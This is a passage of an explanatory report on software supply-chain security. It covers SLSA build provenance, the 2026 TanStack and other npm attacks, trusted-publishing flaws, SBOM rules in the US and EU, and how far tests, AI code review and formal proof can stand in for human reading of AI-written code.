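| Triggering event | Ana marked a new version | A new version, and not a comment or a pull request |
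| Commit | The one that merged Ben's clock fix | A commit that passed review |

According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*, GitHub's documentation likewise treats attestations as evidence for such a policy, not as proof that a file is safe.

### What the SLSA levels require

How far anyone can rely on the statement depends on how well the build service protects itself. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

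| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 0 | None | Nothing |
| Build Level 1 | Provenance that shows how the build happened | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| Build Level 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

If someone swaps Ana's file after the build, Level 2 provenance exposes the swap because the hash no longer matches. It also helps against impostors, who can't produce provenance from her repository unless they control it. But Level 2 does not require the service to keep builds apart, so if another job on the same service can alter her build while it runs, the service may sign the altered file. Level 3 is meant to prevent that.

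These levels cover only the step from source code to package. SLSA once had a single scale that also covered source code, but version 1.0 dropped source code to concentrate on builds. Version 1.2 restored it as a separate Source Track, which grades how a repository controls changes. Its Level 2 covers the history and provenance of changes, and Level 3 requires technical controls that apply continuously, such as a rule that nobody can bypass review on the main branch. Level 4 adds review by two people. SLSA also plans a track for the build environment, which would help detect tampering with the core components that builds run on.

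A package can therefore have a high build level and no source level at all.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got their code into TanStack's release workflow without stealing an npm token, and the malicious versions came with valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

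The TanStack attacker got in through an automatic check that ran code from each pull request with the project's own permissions, even though anyone could open one. Trivy's attackers had used the same kind of unsafe check in February. The TanStack attacker opened a pull request from a renamed copy of the repository, and the check ran the attacker's code. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes how the attacker then reset the pull request so that it showed no changes, and deleted the branch.

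By then the code had altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that lets later jobs start faster. TanStack's release workflow used the same cache. When maintainers merged unrelated pull requests, the release workflow started and loaded the altered files.

The release workflow could request an identity token, as trusted publishing requires. The attacker's code was now running inside that workflow, so it copied the token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for when to publish.

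The malware stole cloud passwords and access tokens from machines that installed it. It also republished other packages that its victims maintained, and spread to more than 170, including some published under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alert of its own, and acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed much longer if it had not accidentally broken the tests in the release run.

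The signed statements correctly recorded that TanStack's release workflow had run on the main branch, in GitHub's build service, and that these files came from that run. If Ana's build similarly loaded a poisoned copy of the calendar package, her attestation would correctly name a commit she had reviewed line by line, but the published file would contain code that isn't in that commit.

TanStack has since removed the unsafe trigger, turned off its caches and pinned its reusable build steps to specific versions. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project admitted it had been too careless, because GitHub had warned about such triggers for years. TanStack also considered restricting who could open pull requests.

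### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

The attack did not defeat Level 3, although several reports described the malicious packages as having valid Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project's own analysis puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. The signatures were valid, but the service behind them did not isolate builds well enough for Level 3. At that level:

- one build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses;
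- a build must not be able to read the build service's secrets, such as the signing key;
- one build must not be able to affect the environment of a later one.

According to the SLSA project, the attack broke all three rules. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but its conclusion is convincing because the rule about caches describes this attack almost exactly. A build service that followed that rule would have blocked the route from the pull request to the release.

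That would not have made TanStack safe. SLSA does not cover the unsafe check on pull requests, and an attacker who can run code there may find something else to steal, such as a publishing token. A stolen token was enough to compromise Trivy.

Level 3 also changes whom users have to trust, from every developer who can influence the build at Level 2 to the build service. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own build steps, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Fewer people can interfere with a build, but each of them can affect many more projects.

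Isolation also does not help if the source code or build instructions are themselves malicious. If the date package contains malware and Ana's project depends on it, a Level 3 service will fetch it and package the application as instructed. The SLSA project says that users still have to examine the source, settings and steps used in the build. They also have to find out what level the build service reaches, which cannot be determined from a valid signature alone.

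### Later malware with valid provenance

In the months after the TanStack attack, attackers found several simpler ways to get valid provenance for malicious releases.

| Release, 2026 | How the malicious code got in | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | Through a shared build cache | An alert on releases from failed runs, or an independent rebuild |
| Red Hat packages, June | Through a throwaway branch | A policy that accepts only the main branch |
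| keyv, 4 August | Through a compromised maintainer account | Mandatory review by a second person |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, 28 August | Through an outsider's pull request | A policy on which events may start a release |
| dforge-mcp, 9 September | Through a maintainer's stolen access | Mandatory review, or an alert when the release workflow changes |

The Red Hat attackers did not have to touch the protected main branch because trusted publishing relied on the name of the workflow file, whichever branch it was on (Proulx, 2026, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*). The provenance correctly recorded the unusual branch, but nobody checked it. A simple policy on the installer's side would have helped more here than in the other four cases.

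The malicious release of keyv, a small library for storing data, would have passed such a policy. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found the malware in the tagged source code, so the legitimate workflow had built and attested it. GitHub had also marked one of the attackers' commits as "verified", which shows that GitHub signed it but not that the maintainer approved it. That commit added settings that could start the malware when a developer or coding agent opened the project.

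Snyk identified 11 malicious releases from the same maintainer's packages. npm had recorded almost 620 million downloads of keyv in the previous 30 days, although this figure counts downloads of safe versions, not infected machines. The malicious version was still the default 101 minutes after its release. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, describes the attack as part of a worm that infected more than 400 packages that August.

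*Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), recommends provenance controls where available. Those controls would have accepted the malicious keyv package unless they also covered how its source code had changed.

In the OpenAPI React Query Codegen attack, an outsider could publish a release without stolen access. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) reports that the project's workflow started a release whenever someone posted a certain comment on a pull request. The workflow did not check whether the commenter was a maintainer, and it published whatever the pull request contained. Ten malicious versions came out in about twenty minutes.

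The September attack on dforge-mcp shows a weakness in trusted publishing itself. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker already had permission to change the main branch and rewrote the release workflow to publish without anyone's approval. Because npm trusted the repository's build identity, anyone who could change the main branch could also publish the package.

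The attestation remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit, so investigators can still see exactly which source produced the malicious file. The log doesn't show how the attacker got in, and CloudSEK, the security company that investigated the attack, could not establish that either.

Better isolation would probably not have stopped any of these four later attacks. The build service built what it received, and the problem was who could supply the code or start the release.

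### A repository name that anyone could claim

Trusted publishing also had a flaw in how it identified repositories. Suppose Ana sets it up for a repository called ana/booking, then renames her GitHub account before she publishes anything from it. A stranger can then register the old name, create a repository called booking and add a workflow file with the expected name. Because the repository name matches, npm lets the stranger publish Ana's package.

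Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in this way, with over a million combined monthly downloads. GitHub gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in its identity tokens, but Zorz reports that npm did not check them. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and the resulting release had valid provenance. A policy that compared only the repository's name would have accepted the release, because the attacker's repository now had that name.

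Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes successfully with it. The first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity.

The effect on older settings is less clear. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if the repository had never published a version of the package, which would mean that settings already in use were safe. But Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it tied those settings to permanent identities. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

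### What GitHub changed

GitHub and npm made several other changes during 2026 that address the weaknesses these attacks exploited. GitHub describes most of them in a summary of its work up to July.

| Change | What it makes harder | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (May): a person must approve a release with a second login step | Publishing with a stolen workflow identity alone | Attacks on projects that haven't turned it on |
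| Safer defaults for fetching code (June) | Running a stranger's code through a common kind of pull request check | Less common methods and triggers |
| Read-only caches for untrusted jobs (June) | Poisoning a cache that a release will use | Malicious code in the repository |
| No npm publishing from jobs that a comment started (October) | The method used in the OpenAPI attack | Releases by a compromised maintainer |

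When GitHub (2026) introduced the safer defaults in June, it warned that they did not cover jobs triggered by comments. Attackers used such a job on 28 August, but npm did not start rejecting publishing tokens from these jobs until October.

Staged publishing could have helped TanStack the most. The attackers could still have run their code and submitted the packages, but the 84 versions would not have been published until a maintainer approved them. A maintainer who had not planned a release would have had good reason to refuse. If the attackers had hidden their code in a planned release, the maintainer might well have approved it.

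Other changes limit the damage after publication. npm version 12 turns off scripts that run during installation, which many of these attacks relied on. This would not have stopped the dforge-mcp malware, which started only when someone ran the program. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits at least three days before proposing an ordinary new version, but still proposes security fixes immediately.

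### Checks beyond the signature

Build provenance is more useful when combined with other evidence. The Source Track, for example, lets a repository issue statements about how it handled a change. A club could refuse a release unless a signed statement showed that the project had enforced its review rules on the release's commit. This might have stopped the malicious releases of keyv and dforge-mcp, where a single compromised account seems to have been enough.

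Small projects would struggle to meet a strict version of this policy. Ana is the only maintainer of the booking application, so nobody else can approve her changes. If the clubs insist on review by two people, she has to find a second maintainer or lose them as users. She could pass a careless check by approving her changes from a second account, but that would add no protection.

Alerts take less work to set up. Both TanStack runs that published malware failed, because the tests broke after the attacker's code had uploaded the packages. A release from a failed run is suspicious, and the SLSA project thinks alerting on one could have reduced the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic for this attack, since outside researchers noticed it within about 20 minutes. An alert would help more with a less popular project that nobody is watching. Attackers can avoid triggering it by writing malware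 that doesn't break the tests.

CloudSEK recommends an alert for changes to a release workflow's triggers. In the dforge-mcp attack, such a change came 14 minutes before the workflow was able to publish, so an alert might have given a maintainer time to react.

More evidence also means more to check. If a project has 1,267 packages and each comes with three statements, about its build, its source and its known vulnerabilities, someone has to verify 3,801 statements. With SLSA's verification summaries, a trusted organization checks the underlying statements and signs one result for each package, so the user has only 1,267 summaries to check. The user then relies on that organization to judge well and to apply a strict enough policy.

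Independent rebuilding tests the published package itself. A rebuilder builds the source code named in the provenance on separate machines and compares the result with the package. A clean rebuild of TanStack would not have contained the malware, which came from the project's cache and not from its source code. Rebuilding xz from its public repository could also have exposed the mismatch between the repository and the released package.

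The comparison is simple only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Many ordinary details can prevent this. For example, if Ana's build writes the current time into the package, two legitimate builds run a minute apart will have different hashes. She would have to remove the time, or set it to the commit date, before a difference in hashes could serve as a warning.

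Some users could install the rebuilder's package instead of comparing it with the original. This protects them from a compromise of the project's build system even when the two packages don't match exactly. But a rebuilder who starts from malicious source code will produce malicious software. Rebuilding keyv from its tagged source would have reproduced the malware and made the release look more trustworthy.

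### Who publishes provenance, and who checks it?

Most large registries now support trusted publishing. heise online's *After major npm attack* lists PyPI, RubyGems, crates.io for Rust and NuGet as supporting it by September 2025, and npm had made it generally available that July. GitHub originally planned to let adoption grow naturally. After the worm that September, it urged projects to switch to trusted publishing as soon as possible, according to SecurityWeek.

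GitHub has also made adoption easier. Since February 2026, maintainers have been able to configure many npm packages for trusted publishing with one command (GitHub, *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). In April, npm began accepting releases from CircleCI, another build service.

A package can lack provenance even if its registry supports it. LiteLLM, for example, had not adopted trusted publishing, although PyPI offered it. An installer that rejected every release without provenance would therefore block legitimate packages. It could instead record which packages normally have provenance and reject any release of those packages that lacks it, which would have blocked the malicious 1.x release of axios.

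Protection also depends on how many users check provenance. Suppose 40% of the packages that the clubs install have provenance, and a quarter of the clubs verify it. If all the clubs install the same packages, the checks cover 10% of installations. Doubling either the share of packages with provenance or the share of clubs that verify it would raise this to 20%.

Even users who verify packages may not check enough. Mascellino reports that the malicious dforge-mcp release would have passed `npm audit signatures`, npm's own signature check. According to SLSA's analysis, standard provenance verification tools don't check whether the build run succeeded, and few organizations can verify every statement about all their dependencies.

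Coding agents make automatic checks more important. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies (Zorz). The estimate comes from a security company's data on dozens of organizations, so it may not represent developers in general. But nobody is likely to examine hundreds of attestations a month by hand, so the package manager would have to enforce a policy before the agent can install anything.

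### What provenance shows about AI-written code

Suppose a coding agent writes 2,000 lines for Ana's next release. She might spend a week reading and testing them, or merge them after a glance. Either way, the release could have the same build provenance, with the same commit, workflow and valid signature. The provenance would show where GitHub built the code, but not whether anyone had read it.

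Provenance helps a later reader find the source commit for a package, along with any authorship label there. This is useful when the published package contains compressed or converted code that is hard to read, because the reader can examine what the agent wrote in the source instead, provided that the package was actually built from it.

The Source Track comes closer to recording human attention, because it can show that a project required review and who approved the change. But an approval takes only one click, and if a maintainer approves a change only because a coding agent did, as Lamb suspected at DataFusion, the signed record is just as valid as one that followed a week of review. Provenance shows the third club which commit to open, but someone still has to read or test the 2,000 lines to know whether they handle the clock change correctly.

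## What do SBOM rules require, and do they show AI-written code?

SBOM rules call for a list of the components in a piece of software. Neither the main US guidance nor EU law calls for a record of whether AI wrote any of them. From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to produce an SBOM. US federal agencies can choose whether to ask their suppliers for one.

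### What does an SBOM entry contain?

Suppose a company called CourtDesk sells tennis clubs a front-desk touchscreen that runs Ana's application. A full SBOM for the touchscreen would have an entry for every component, including Chen's time-zone package. The entry below uses the component fields in CISA's 2026 minimum elements, with invented values.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
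| Component producer | Chen | Finding someone to contact about a security problem |
| Component name | timezones | Recognizing the package |
| Component version | 4.1.0 | Checking whether a known flaw affects it |
| Component identifier | pkg:npm/timezones@4.1.0 | Looking it up automatically in a database |
| Component hash value | 7d1e… (shortened) | Checking that a file is the one on the list |
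| Component hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Repeating the hash calculation |
| Component licence | MIT | Finding the terms of use |
| Dependency relationship | dates needs timezones | Seeing why the package is there |

Another nine fields describe the list itself, including who made it, when and with which tool, its version and format, and the maker's digital signature. They also record whether the maker produced the list before, during or after the build, which is called the generation context. Lists made at different stages can differ. For example, one made from the source code might include a testing tool that never reaches the touchscreen.

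The SBOM fields for author, tool and producer don't show whether AI wrote the code. The "SBOM author" is whoever made the list, not whoever wrote the code. The "SBOM tool name" is the program that produced the list, so a coding agent that wrote half of timezones would not appear there. The "component producer" would normally be Chen, even if a model had written every line.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026?

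US work on SBOM rules accelerated after Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021, which directed federal agencies to strengthen the security of the software supply chain (Application Security Standards' *SBOM Executive Order*). Two months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the first minimum elements for an SBOM. CISA and its partners replaced them on 29 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in August 2025.

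Seven of the 17 fields in the new version come from 2021, some under new names. The other ten are new:

| New field | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Component hash value and hash algorithm | A way to check a file against the list |
| Component licence | Help with managing copyright risk |
| SBOM tool name and tool version | Which program made the list |
| SBOM generation context | The stage at which someone made the list |
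| SBOM author signature | Evidence that nobody has altered the list |
| SBOM version | Whether the list has changed since an earlier edition |
| SBOM data format name and format version | What a program needs to know to read the list |

Under the new version, an SBOM should also include transitive dependencies, not just the top-level packages that a developer chose directly. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies because the tools of the time could not reliably cover more. If information is missing, the maker of the SBOM should state whether it is unknown or withheld. When nobody can tell who produced a component, the entry should describe its provenance as unknown.

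CISA recommends that organizations request SBOMs with these elements, but states that the elements "do not create new requirements". A supplier can ignore the elements unless a contract or law makes them binding.

### What must suppliers to the US government provide?

No government-wide rule now requires software suppliers to give US agencies an SBOM or a statement about how they develop software. Until January 2026, agencies had to obtain such a statement before using certain outside software, on a common form that CISA had developed (Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026)). The statement was a self-attestation, meaning suppliers vouched for their own practices.

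The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, ended that requirement on 23 January 2026. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew two earlier memos and criticized the main one for putting compliance ahead of real security investment and for neglecting insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may still use the form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request.

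A supplier could therefore face different demands from each agency. Morrison Foerster predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). Mayer Brown considers the effect on agencies' security requirements still unclear (*OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The elements CISA published six months later did not restore a common rule, but agencies can now cite them in contracts.

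### What does the Cyber Resilience Act require?

The European Union's Act applies to devices and standalone software made available commercially. A manufacturer must draw up an SBOM in a common, machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This legal minimum is much shorter than the list CISA recommends. If Ana's application is the only direct dependency of CourtDesk's touchscreen software, an SBOM with one entry could meet this minimum, but it would leave out the calendar, the mailer and the four packages underneath them. The European Commission can specify the format and contents of SBOMs in more detail.

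CourtDesk doesn't have to publish its SBOM or show it to the clubs that buy the touchscreen. If it decides to share the SBOM with them, it must tell them where to find it. Otherwise the file stays in the product's technical documentation, which the company has to keep for at least ten years, and a club that wants to know whether its touchscreen contains a faulty time-zone package may have to rely on what CourtDesk tells it. National authorities can demand the SBOM when they need it to check compliance. They can also collect SBOMs to study how far the EU depends on particular components, and then share anonymized totals.

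The people who wrote the open-source code have few or no duties under the Act. Ana gives her application away and earns nothing from it, so the Act does not treat her as a manufacturer. It also exempts people like Ben, who contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for.

CourtDesk, on the other hand, must take care that the open-source components it uses don't make its product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in Ana's code, it has to report it to her and share any fix it has written. This could add to the many reports that maintainers already receive, but at least some of the new ones should come with working code.

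The Act regulates open-source software stewards less strictly than manufacturers but more strictly than volunteers. Stewards are organizations, including some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. It doesn't have to produce an SBOM, and authorities can't fine it for breaking the rules. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

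Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026:

| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

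These reports cover both old and new products and go to a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act lists malicious code in a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM would probably qualify if it hit a commercial product. In the LiteLLM attack, a warning after 24 hours would have come too late to prevent installations, but it could still have helped other companies look for stolen passwords.

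Manufacturers' remaining duties, including the SBOM requirement, apply from 11 December 2027. As the Act is written, the stewards' duties start then too. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from the SBOM requirement unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

On 22 October 2026 ENISA published a technical advisory to help smaller companies and stewards start using SBOMs. It describes how SBOM data should move through an organization, what could threaten that data, and how to protect it. An attacker who can alter an SBOM could hide a malicious package from anyone relying on that SBOM. Like CISA's elements, the advisory is guidance and adds no legal duties.

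### What is an SBOM for AI?

In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners released separate guidance called *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It covers software that contains AI, not the use of AI to write code.

If CourtDesk adds a chatbot to the touchscreen to answer questions about free courts, the chatbot's language model becomes part of the product. A club may want to know which model it is and what data it was trained on. CISA says the ordinary minimum elements may not capture such components. It mentions model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model or a training dataset, as possible sources of the missing information.

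Even if a coding agent wrote the clock fix, the fix is ordinary JavaScript. The model finished its work before the build, and no model runs on the touchscreen. An SBOM for AI could describe the chatbot in detail without mentioning that a model wrote the fix, even if the same model powers the chatbot. CISA's July document adds no fields for either case.

### What happens to code that an agent copied?

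Suppose version 2.5 of Ana's application imports two packages, the calendar and the mailer. Members can now attach notes to a booking, and someone could hide a script in a note that would run in another member's browser. Ana asks her coding agent for a function that removes such scripts. The agent reproduces 40 lines from scrub, a package in its training data, without saying where they came from.

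A complete SBOM based on the installed packages lists the calendar, the mailer and the packages they depend on (dates, timezones, pad and templates). It doesn't list scrub, because nobody installed it.

A month later somebody discovers that scrub misses one kind of hidden script. Its maintainer publishes a corrected version and a public warning. What happens in Ana's application depends on how the function got there:

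| How Ana got the function | Is scrub on the SBOM? | What happens after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| She imported scrub | Yes | A scanner warns her, and she installs the corrected version |
| Her agent copied it, and nobody recorded the source | No | No warning arrives, and the flaw stays even if she updates every package |
| Her agent copied it, and she recorded it as a copy of scrub | Yes | A scanner can warn her, and she has to correct the function herself |

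An SBOM that doesn't record the copy can do some harm. The third club reads the warning, looks for scrub in its SBOM and doesn't find it. By the reasoning in CISA's guidance, the club should be able to conclude that it is safe, but anyone who can book a court can attack its members.

For copied code, CISA suggests an entry that lists the function as Ana's own edited version of scrub and as a dependency of the application. The entry needs an identifier that connects it to the original package. If Ana only calls it "note cleaner", a scanner looking up warnings about scrub will probably miss it.

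An "AI-written" label would not have solved the problem, because it wouldn't name scrub either. Ana could have asked the agent for its source, but a model that has reproduced code from memory may be unable to identify where it came from. CISA also points to tools that search finished software for components missing from the list. These may well recognize an exact copy of a well-known function, but may miss one that the agent reorganized and renamed. An agent that learned the old version of scrub could also keep reproducing the flaw in other projects after the fix.

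### Are SBOMs accurate, and does anyone use them?

Many companies have started producing SBOMs, but far fewer receive good ones from suppliers or make full use of them. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) reports on a survey with 334 responses at the end of 2025. 78% of the responding organizations had started to adopt SBOMs, though most of these had only a pilot project or limited use.

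| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often do manufacturers supply SBOMs with off-the-shelf software? | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% |
| How large is the gap between producing SBOMs and using them? | Significant 23%, moderate 44%, no gap 7% |
| Do supplier contracts always require an SBOM? | Yes 10% |
| How many suppliers provide adequate SBOMs? | At most a quarter of them 45%, at least three quarters 2% |

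The organizations had also put more effort into making SBOMs than into acting on them. Although 74% had at least partly automated producing an SBOM for each release, only 51% had done the same for handling the vulnerabilities it reveals.

CISA replaced a 2021 element about tolerating mistakes in SBOMs, explaining that better technology now lets recipients expect accurate data. But in ENISA's survey, 62% of respondents found a high degree of completeness very or extremely difficult to achieve. Only 14% received SBOMs that covered every level of dependencies, though 24% needed them.

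Even a complete list can be hard to use. In the survey, 58% of respondents had serious trouble matching SBOM entries to known vulnerabilities. If Chen's package is listed as "timezones" on the SBOM and "time-zones-js" in a vulnerability database, a scanner may miss a real flaw. A looser search might find it but also flag unrelated packages. About 28% of respondents made matching harder for others by using a private format or no standard format.

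Nearly two thirds of the responses came from large companies, and organizations with an interest in SBOMs were probably more likely to take part. The smallest companies most often described their use of SBOMs as mature, possibly because many of them sell SBOM tools or services. The answers are also opinions about quality, not measurements. A direct test would run several SBOM tools on the same program, with a known set of components, and count the components each tool missed or wrongly added.

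The new law may improve matters, since 43% of respondents said it had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools. According to ENISA's summary, 79% of organizations will be ready by the time the Act fully applies. That figure looks optimistic, because only 57% expected to be ready within 18 months and another 30% expected to need two years or more. An organization that needed exactly two years would finish just as the Act takes full effect.

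A law that requires SBOMs to list only top-level dependencies and lets manufacturers keep them private may also produce many SBOMs that customers never see. But manufacturers must use the SBOMs when they handle vulnerabilities, and customers benefit if that leads to quicker fixes.

### Should SBOMs record AI authorship?

Commit trailers usually disappear when a project turns its source code into a package. An SBOM can accompany the package, so an authorship field in it would keep the information available. If researchers found that one version of a model often mishandled clock changes, CourtDesk could search the SBOMs for all its products and list the components that version had helped write, without downloading and searching every project's history.

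The licence field offers a precedent for recording AI authorship. CISA added it partly because organizations need to manage the risk of copyright claims, and uncertainty about who owns AI output creates a similar risk. If the rules for missing information also applied, a maintainer who doesn't know whether AI wrote part of a package could enter "unknown" instead of guessing.

The field would be hard to fill in usefully. A yes or no would not distinguish a package with one AI-written comment from a package written entirely by a model. A percentage would need an agreed unit, such as commits or lines. Accurate figures would require line-by-line records from every contributor. Ana would have to collect and maintain these records for the benefit of companies such as CourtDesk, probably without pay.

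The data would also be unreliable, because it would come from incomplete labels and error-prone classifiers. Signing the SBOM would not make the data more accurate. Like contributors, suppliers would have a reason to hide AI use if they expected customers to avoid AI-written code.

Even accurate entries about AI-written code would leave an SBOM's reader with no obvious next step. When an SBOM lists a vulnerable version, CourtDesk can install the corrected one, but AI-written code usually has no human-written version to switch to. The evidence also does not show that AI-written code generally contains more defects.

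The number of warnings would also be a problem. About 12% of the repositories in the August 2026 scan of critical packages had at least one commit in the past year with an AI marker. If the same share held in a project with 1,267 packages, a yes-or-no field would flag about 150 of them, not counting packages whose AI-written code is unlabelled. Few organizations could read 150 packages closely, and many already struggle to act on the SBOM fields they have.

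A compulsory authorship field looks premature. It would become more useful if coding agents reliably recorded their work by default and researchers identified faults typical of particular models. The European Union could then act fairly quickly, since the Commission can specify the contents of an SBOM without a new law, though it must take existing standards and good practice into account.

CISA's guidance already offers an easier option by letting a component's identifiers include a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of a project's source code. With that hash, CourtDesk could go from an SBOM entry to the project's history and look for authorship labels on the few components it has a reason to investigate. It would find them only if contributors had added them and the repository was still online.

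## Can automated review and proof replace human reading?

Automated checks can replace most line-by-line reading of code, but someone still has to read the tests or specifications that those checks rely on. Most of these checks are better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. Formal proof can rule faults out, but only the kinds that someone has described in advance.

### Two rewrites too large to read

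Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to port about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used an unreleased Anthropic model. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, a person would have had to read about one line a second without stopping.

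GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. That averages about 7,600 lines a day, including weekends, which is more than one person can read carefully.

Sumner describes the process that replaced human reading at Bun. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code which compiled and looked plausible released memory that another library was still using.

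Bun also had a large TypeScript test suite that could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the agents had not skipped any. He also read the translation guides, the agents' output and much of the code, side by side with the Zig original.

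By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 regressions caused by the port. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a result and also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the released version, so the file never reached the list and page updates failed in some projects. The debugging version still worked.

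Nineteen regressions is few for a change of this size, although the count comes from Bun's own team and includes only known ones. Users had a fair chance to find more, since Willison (2026) found the Rust version running inside Claude Code that July, apparently on millions of devices. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version no longer has, though some of those fixes came after the port.

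### What each check leaves to read

| Check | What it establishes | What it assumes | What a person must still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | The expected results are right and the cases cover what matters | The tests |
| AI code review | Another model found no serious fault in a change | The reviewer knows what the change is for | Its findings, and risky changes that it accepted |
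| AI vulnerability search | Particular flaws exist, once someone has confirmed them | Nothing about the flaws it did not find | Each report and each repair |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input that the statement covers | The statement, the model of the computer and the proof checker are right | The statement and the model |

### Tests

Suppose Ben's agent creates each weekly booking by adding 168 hours to the previous one, and writes a test that expects a gap of 168 hours. The test passes, but when the clocks go forward, a member who always plays at 6 pm gets a court at 7 pm. Ana could catch this by reading the test alone, if she notices that a week is not always 168 hours long.

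Tests also miss faults because they cover too few cases. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a project that wrote stronger tests for a well-known coding benchmark. Thirty leading agents had produced patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected about 20% of those patches. Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, because the stronger tests came from the official fix and could require details that the task didn't specify.

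Bun's tests described how an existing program behaved, so the agents could not shape them around their own misunderstandings. Most AI-written software lacks this advantage. When an agent writes a new program and its tests together, there is no independent description of correct behavior unless a person writes one.

### AI code review

Shen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers catch faults that tests miss. They took 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run the code, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

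| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. The models rejected a correct patch 27 times in 315 reviews, or about 9%.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches that pass its tests, and 167 of them are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues calculated for agents' Django patches. A reviewer with Opus's miss rate at high effort and the average false-alarm rate would reject 92 wrong patches and 71 correct ones. It would accept the other 75 wrong patches and 762 correct ones. Review would therefore reduce the share of wrong patches from 17% to 9%, which is a worthwhile improvement but falls far short of an audit.

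The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may not have required what the failing test checked. Accepting those patches could have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI review, though the result is unfavorable to AI review.

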